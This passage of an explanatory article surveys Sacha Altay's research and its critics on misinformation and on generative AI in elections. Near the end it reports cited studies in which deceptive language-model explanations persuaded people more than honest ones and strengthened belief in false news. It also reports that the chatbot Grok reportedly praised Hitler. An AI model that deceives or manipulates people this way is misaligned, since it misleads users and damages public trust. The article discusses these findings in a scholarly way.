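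The third-person effect shows that people's judgements of themselves and others are inconsistent, but not which judgements are wrong. Suppose everyone rates their own gullibility at 3 out of 10 and other people's at 6. Both averages describe the same population, so they cannot both be right. People may overestimate other people's gullibility, as Altay believes, or underestimate their own. Experiments on telling true news from false favour Altay's reading, at least for headlines that fact-checkers have examined. But people also overrate themselves. In a 2025 study by Altay, Lyons and others, telling people how well they had done lowered their confidence relative to others, without making them better at judging the next headlines.

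People who worry about misinformation because they think strangers are foolish may still be right to worry, since their country may have a serious misinformation problem. One way to check is to compare countries. In 2025, Altay published an analysis of who is concerned about false news online and why, using data from 46 countries between 2018 and 2023. The share of visits going to untrustworthy outlets is more than 40 times as high in France as in Britain, so the French should be far more worried if concern simply follows exposure, but the two countries could be equally worried if it comes mainly from assumptions about other people.

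Altay's surveys also deal with trust. *Trust Is Key*, which he published in 2024 with Ejaz, Fletcher and Nielsen, examines why people in eight countries believe misinformation about climate change. As the title indicates, trust is central to the explanation. That fits open vigilance, since few people can check a climate model for themselves. However, a survey can't easily show whether distrust or false belief comes first. People may believe false claims about the climate because they distrust scientists or journalists, or they may have come to distrust scientists and journalists for repeatedly contradicting what they already believed.

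### What researchers and practitioners think

Altay has also surveyed people who work on misinformation, many of whom are more worried than he is. In 2023, he, Berriche, Johan Farkas, Hendrik Heuer and Steve Rathje published a survey of 150 misinformation researchers. It covered their views on the definition and causes of misinformation, possible solutions and the future of the field.

The yearly survey for the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE) covers more countries, and the share of experts who expect the information environment to get worse has risen with each edition. It was 54 per cent in 2023 and 63 per cent in 2024. IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025) puts it at 72 per cent, based on 438 researchers in 76 countries. The Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026) reports that in the latest edition, with 470 experts in 71 countries,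 three in four expected the environment to worsen over the next year.

The experts disagree with Altay less than it first appears, because they were asked about the whole information environment, which is much wider than misinformation. In 2025, three-quarters of them called the lack of platform accountability a big or extreme threat. The year before, they named social media owners, politicians and governments as the biggest threats, according to IPIE's *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024). All of these could do a lot of damage even if visits to untrustworthy sites stayed low. In 2026, the experts were still more concerned about unaccountable platforms than about generative AI, although their concern about AI-generated video was growing.

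The answers are also forecasts, and may be wrong even where three in four experts agree. Only 17 per cent of the people who received the 2025 survey replied, and those who were more worried may have been more likely to reply. Some of the pessimism may come from the experts' working conditions. About a third said they censored themselves on social media to protect their careers, and almost a quarter feared losing their funding.

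The 106 French practitioners whom Darcy and Altay surveyed disagree with him more directly. They work in the armed forces, government, regulators, civil society and the media. Nearly all of them expect disinformation to become a greater threat, and only 13 per cent believe institutions will be able to contain it. They cite weak coordination, scarce resources and fear of being accused of censorship. Most trust peer-reviewed research, but few read it or work with it directly, so many may never have seen the evidence that exposure is low.

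The practitioners also attribute the spread of disinformation more to platforms and how they amplify content than to public demand. Altay favours a demand-side explanation, in which the spread of misinformation is limited more by how many people want it than by how much others produce. His figures from 2020 partly support both explanations. Untrustworthy outlets' share of Facebook engagement was about twelve times as large in France as in the UK, so the platform cannot be the whole explanation. In the United States, however, their share of Facebook engagement was six times their share of visits to news sites. Some of that gap may exist because people who like untrustworthy outlets are keener to click "like" and comment, and some may be due to platform amplification.

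## The case against alarm about misinformation and AI, and its critics

Altay makes his general case in review essays, which draw on other researchers' studies as well as his own. *Misinformation on Misinformation*, a 2023 critique of the field that he wrote with colleagues, disputes six misconceptions. Three are about how much misinformation circulates. The paper argues that misinformation is not only a social media problem, though researchers concentrate on social media because the data are convenient. It also argues that the internet is not full of misinformation, and that falsehoods do not reliably spread faster than the truth, since the result depends on how a study defines falsehood. The other three are about effects. According to the paper, people do not believe everything they see or click on, they are more often uninformed than misinformed, and misinformation changes behaviour less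 than many fear because it mostly reaches people who already agree with it.

The criticism that researchers rely on convenient data also applies to low estimates of misinformation, since data on website visits are convenient too. Altay acknowledged in PsyPost's *New research highlights the misinformation on misinformation research* that researchers still know very little about misinformation on television.

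In *Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions* (*New Media & Society*, 2026), Altay makes five arguments against common narratives about misinformation, including that people see less of it than is often believed, that they are less gullible than is often believed, and that misinformation often reflects social and political problems rather than causing them. He concludes that efforts to counter misinformation should deal with the demand for it, build trust in reliable sources and strengthen democratic institutions.

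In *Are we fighting misinformation the wrong way?*, Angelo used Altay's article to argue that the Philippines, after years of fact-checking and media literacy campaigns, may have the wrong strategy. He may be right, but exposure to misinformation could be much higher in the Philippines than in the four countries Altay measured.

### Symptom or cause

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2025), Ecker, Tay and five colleagues, including van der Linden and Lewandowsky, challenge this position directly. They reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on politics or behaviour. They are especially worried that policymakers will take such claims to mean that they can safely ignore the problem. Their answer on rarity depends partly on how misinformation is defined. They conclude that it is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions",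 and that it affects important beliefs and behaviours.

Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, agree that nobody should ignore misinformation. They accept that it shapes the form a false belief takes, such as the belief that vaccines cause autism, but they argue that this doesn't show that misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines. In their view, deeper attitudes and social conditions explain both why people accept misinformation and why they behave as they do.

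Suppose a man stops trusting doctors after a hospital treats his mother badly. He joins a Facebook group that blames vaccines for autism, and later refuses a vaccine. If Altay and Mercier are right, his distrust explains both decisions. Without the group, he would probably have refused the vaccine anyway and given a different reason.

Tay, van der Linden and colleagues reply in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* (2026) that the influence runs in both directions. The group might deepen the man's distrust, making him readier to believe the next false claim. A study that measured only the direct effect of one post on one decision would miss this.

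To decide between these accounts, researchers need cases where exposure changes but the underlying attitudes do not. The 2020 experiment that cut untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram was one, and its null result favours Altay and Mercier. A German study favours their critics, because it found fewer hate crimes against refugees when internet outages cut people off from social media, although hostility to refugees presumably persisted. However, that study is about inflammatory far-right posts, not all of which were false.

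Research on COVID-19 vaccines and Facebook supports both sides. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false made up only 0.3 per cent of views of vaccine content. Accurate but misleading posts reached over 20 per cent of American users, and the researchers estimated that these posts increased vaccine hesitancy 46 times as much as the flagged ones. Altay is therefore right that outright falsehoods are rare, but the more damaging posts also count as misinformation under his own broad definition.

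On this evidence, "both a symptom and a cause" is the better general description. It is also easy to defend, because it leaves open how large the effect is. Pasquetto and Lim (2024) propose that researchers ask when and how misinformation affects society, not whether it does, and pay more attention to particular communities. That approach would suit a dispute in which one side can cite vaccine posts and the other an election experiment.

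Another objection is that belief may be the wrong thing to measure. Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that people increasingly use misinformation to create uncertainty and undermine trust in institutions. If so, a campaign can succeed without persuading anyone that a particular story is true. Altay's evidence that people reject most false news does not answer this objection, and his finding that they also reject too much true news strengthens it.

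### A report with his critics

During this exchange, Altay and Lewandowsky were co-authors of *Fractured Reality* (Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. *Fractured Reality* describes misinformation as at once a cause, a mediator and a symptom of harm, and warns against a "false dichotomy" between calling it a mere symptom and calling it an independent cause. This position is much closer to that of Tay and colleagues than to the title of Altay and Mercier's commentary.

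Other of the report's conclusions fit Altay's work well. It estimates that misinformation makes up roughly 1 to 10 per cent of the news and civic content people see online, and 10 to 30 per cent on contentious subjects such as climate and health. It argues that fighting misinformation alone mostly treats symptoms, and urges governments to address inequality, insecurity and distrust as well. The report places more blame on platforms than Altay usually does, arguing that they reward negative and divisive material because they earn money by holding people's attention. It recommends taxing digital advertising, giving users more control over what algorithms show them, and building European alternatives to American and Chinese platforms.

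The report has twelve authors, so not every sentence in it necessarily reflects Altay's opinion. The accompanying announcement, the Joint Research Centre's *Fractured reality* (2026), is even more alarming and describes online information as "increasingly rife with false or misleading information". This claim closely resembles the second misconception on Altay's 2023 list.

### More misinformation, same demand

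Altay applies the same reasoning to AI. In *Misinformation reloaded*, he, Simon and Mercier answer fears that generative AI will produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it better to each reader.

The three authors answer the fear about quantity with the demand-side explanation. Extra supply increases consumption only if misinformation is scarce or people want misinformation they can't find, and they see no sign of either. Inventing a story has always been easy, misinformation is rarely behind a paywall, and much of it goes unread. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Believers also don't need a particular story, because any story that supports the same broad narrative will do. Attention is limited, so new posts mostly compete with one another and with other content.

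The elections of 2024 were an early test. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay collected counts of AI content from several countries.

| What was counted around the 2024 elections | AI share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | about 1 |
| Items checked by fact-checkers in Bangladesh (deepfakes only) | 1.9 |
| US election misinformation collected by the News Literacy Project | about 6 |
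| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms worldwide | under 1 |
| 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35 |

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. In South Africa, false headlines and pictures taken out of context were far more common than AI fakes.

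These figures support the argument about quantity, but fact-checkers count only the AI content they recognise, and its small share of the total is weak evidence about the effect of any one item. Two days before Slovakia's election in 2023, a fake recording in which the pro-European candidate appeared to plan electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Nobody knows how many votes the recording changed, if any. Simon and Altay point to distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia, which probably explain much of the result, but the recording could still have had an effect.

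Political use of AI was also widespread across countries. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite a study that recorded 215 incidents of political use of generative AI in 50 democracies with national elections in 2024. Four in five countries had at least one incident, and the average was about four per country. Many uses of AI in campaigns were harmless, such as translating speeches in India.

Simon and Altay conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects on these elections but not subtle ones. They reason that mass persuasion would have shown up as odd results in the polls. This reasoning works for large effects, but polls are often wrong by a few points, so a one-point effect could decide a close election unnoticed. The counts also describe the AI tools and habits of 2024. Demand may change more slowly than the tools do, so the argument about quantity has held up better than the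 counts.

### Better fakes and easier denials

Altay and his two co-authors argue in their 2023 essay that AI's ability to make misinformation more convincing matters little, because quality was never the main obstacle. People could already fake photographs with Photoshop but often did not bother, because a real picture with a false caption worked just as well. Most people also see little misinformation, so they would not notice an improvement. AI can help journalists too. Because reliable news is so much more common, the co-authors calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation by 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation gained overall.

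That range holds only if misinformation makes up about 1 to 5 per cent of the total, as in Altay's simulation with Acerbi and Mercier. On the contentious subjects in *Fractured Reality*, where the share is 10 to 30 per cent, the same calculation gives a threshold of only about two to nine times, an imbalance that is much easier to imagine.

Simon and Altay have also given up part of the original argument. In 2023 they knew of no reason to expect a massive imbalance in AI's effects. Two years later, they assume that cheaper production helps people who make misinformation more than it helps news organisations, which have reputations to protect and more money to begin with. They do not say how much more. Both points matter when the 20-to-100-fold figure is quoted today.

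Simon and Altay's remaining argument, in *Generative AI and elections*, is stronger and does not depend on the figure. They point out that a poor video from an old phone will have far more impact if the BBC shares it than a perfect one from an ordinary user. AI can improve the video but can hardly make the person who posts it more trustworthy. This applies the idea of open vigilance to deepfakes, and it should hold as long as people check who is speaking. Checking the source gives less protection when a politician whom millions already trust shares the fake. Simon and Altay would rightly reply that such a politician could simply lie, but a convincing video might persuade some people who would have doubted the politician's word.

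Realistic fakes may also make people doubt real evidence, and liars can take advantage of that. Both essays treat this problem, known as the liar's dividend, as real but old. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before ChatGPT existed. Simon and Altay argue that whether a denial works depends mostly on how much people already trust the person making it, and that fact-checkers can compare a disputed recording with other footage and witnesses' accounts. They found only limited evidence that the tactic works for politicians, and no sign that claiming "it's just AI" has changed a major political story.

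There is some evidence of the wider doubt that such denials rely on. In a small German experiment, people who saw a deepfake and then learned that it was fake rated all types of media as less credible. They saw only one short clip, and the researchers did not follow up with them, so the effect may have passed quickly. Altay and Gilardi also found that an "AI-generated" label makes readers doubt even true headlines. Of all the fears about AI, the fear that it will spread doubt fits Altay's data best, because he thinks people already distrust true information too much.

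### Personal messages and persuasive conversations

The 2023 essay gives two main reasons to doubt that AI will make microtargeting powerful. AI makes messages cheaper to write, but a campaign must still pay to show them to people, many of whom ignore them. Language models also had too little data about individual users to tailor a message well.

The second reason has become weaker. By 2025, Simon and Altay were reporting that ChatGPT and Gemini could remember users' preferences, and that GPT-4 could guess people's location and occupation from their Reddit posts. Models' ability to infer personal details is no longer much of a limit, though campaigns may still struggle to get the data.

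But in the studies they cite, tailoring messages more closely has not made them much more persuasive. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that political messages written by GPT-4 changed people's minds, but that those targeted at the individual did no better than generic ones. Political advertising in general has small effects. One American campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal impact. Campaign staff have also been slow to use AI for anything ambitious. In 2024, most Democratic campaign teams that used it did so for routine work such as drafting emails.

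Conversations with chatbots challenge Altay's argument more than advertisements do, because a chatbot can answer each objection as it comes up. Simon and Altay accept that such conversations can change minds. Experiments have used them to weaken belief in conspiracy theories, reduce worries about the HPV vaccine and increase support for climate action. Simon and Altay suggest that the conversations work because the models supply facts and good arguments. In the conspiracy experiment, the chatbot did not reduce belief in conspiracies that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. If their explanation is right, a chatbot should be less persuasive when it argues for a falsehood.

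Simon and Altay's tentative hope that accuracy and persuasiveness go together now looks wrong, or at least unreliable, in light of later evidence. Scharfbillig and colleagues cite an evaluation of 466,000 claims made by AI systems, in which more persuasive output was also less accurate. They also cite an experiment in which deceptive explanations from a language model persuaded people more than honest ones did, and strengthened belief in false news. Simon and Altay had allowed for this, noting that models can pick facts selectively to support a dubious position.

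So far, the case against alarm rests more on AI's difficulty reaching voters than on any inability to persuade them. Researchers pay participants to talk to a chatbot, and few voters would choose to spend ten minutes with one that was trying to persuade them. In a comparison that Simon and Altay cite, AI matched human persuaders when people had to engage with it, but traditional campaigning was much easier to expand. This limit does not apply to people who choose to ask a chatbot about politics.

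### Chatbots as news sources and companions

Altay and his co-authors said little about either use in their 2023 essay. They did not expect chatbots' accidental errors to pose a significant risk to society, and in a footnote they called the idea of chatbots forming relationships with people and then misleading them "entirely speculative". They also warned that most of their evidence came from rich democracies with competitive media, and that AI might do more harm elsewhere. Simon and Altay returned to both uses in 2025.

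Only 7 per cent of respondents in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey used chatbots for news, though the share was rising. Tests before the 2024 elections found that chatbots often gave inaccurate answers about voting, and BBC researchers found that they distorted news stories. A chatbot typically gives one answer instead of a list of links, and sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

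Simon and Altay reply that friends and relatives also get things wrong, and people cope. Companies can make chatbots show their sources or give fixed answers to important questions, such as the date of an election. Most users will also come across other information. The comparison with friends leaves out scale, because a popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake to far more people than a friend or relative could reach. Simon and Altay also recognise that chatbots may take time away from better sources. Given Altay's experiments on the benefits of following news, that could matter more than individual errors. But switching to chatbots could also help, since a good one may be more accurate than what its users would otherwise have read.

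Simon and Altay doubt that deep attachments to chatbots will become common, or that they would change many votes. They argue that people rarely change their politics much to match a long-term romantic partner, and so are unlikely to do it for a chatbot. But the studies they cite also show that people tend to choose partners who already agree with them, so the findings provide little evidence about a trusted companion that steadily argues for opposing views. Simon and Altay think a chatbot is more likely to adopt its user's opinions. That seems plausible for a product that has to please its customers, and it would entrench existing views instead of changing them.

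Who controls the chatbot matters a great deal here. Simon and Altay think outsiders are unlikely to be able to take over a major system. They accept that a company might use its own system for political ends, but expect that users, journalists and regulators would notice and react. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a case that makes this possibility less remote. Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, has reportedly praised Hitler and questioned the extent of the Holocaust. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from the same company, reportedly leans strongly to the far right. People did notice, as Simon and Altay predicted, but noticing a problem does not necessarily stop it. None of this shows that Grok has changed an election.

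### The cost of a false alarm

Simon and Altay see the fears about AI as part of a recurring cycle of panic about new technologies, and they point to groups that benefit from it. AI companies gain when people believe their products are immensely powerful, researchers get attention and funding for bold predictions, and politicians can blame AI for problems that are hard to fix. These motives may explain why alarming claims spread, but they don't show that the claims are false.

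They also think alarm does harm. It may lead governments to restrict legitimate speech, or make voters doubt an honest result. It distracts from other threats to elections, such as voter intimidation and attacks on the press, and from abuses of AI that are already happening, especially fake nude images of women. They consider powerful politicians who lie and break democratic norms a greater danger than AI.

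Yet they concede that the warnings may have helped keep AI misuse low in the 2024 elections, and that overreacting could do less harm in the long run than underreacting. The first point is a large concession because, if the warnings worked, the low misuse is partly evidence for taking them seriously.

*Fractured Reality*, by Scharfbillig and colleagues including Altay, still finds only limited evidence that generative AI has been a "game changer" in recent elections. But it calls the technology a distinct challenge, because fluent answers can make people feel informed when they have learned nothing reliable. In 2023, Altay and his co-authors had treated chatbot errors as a side issue.
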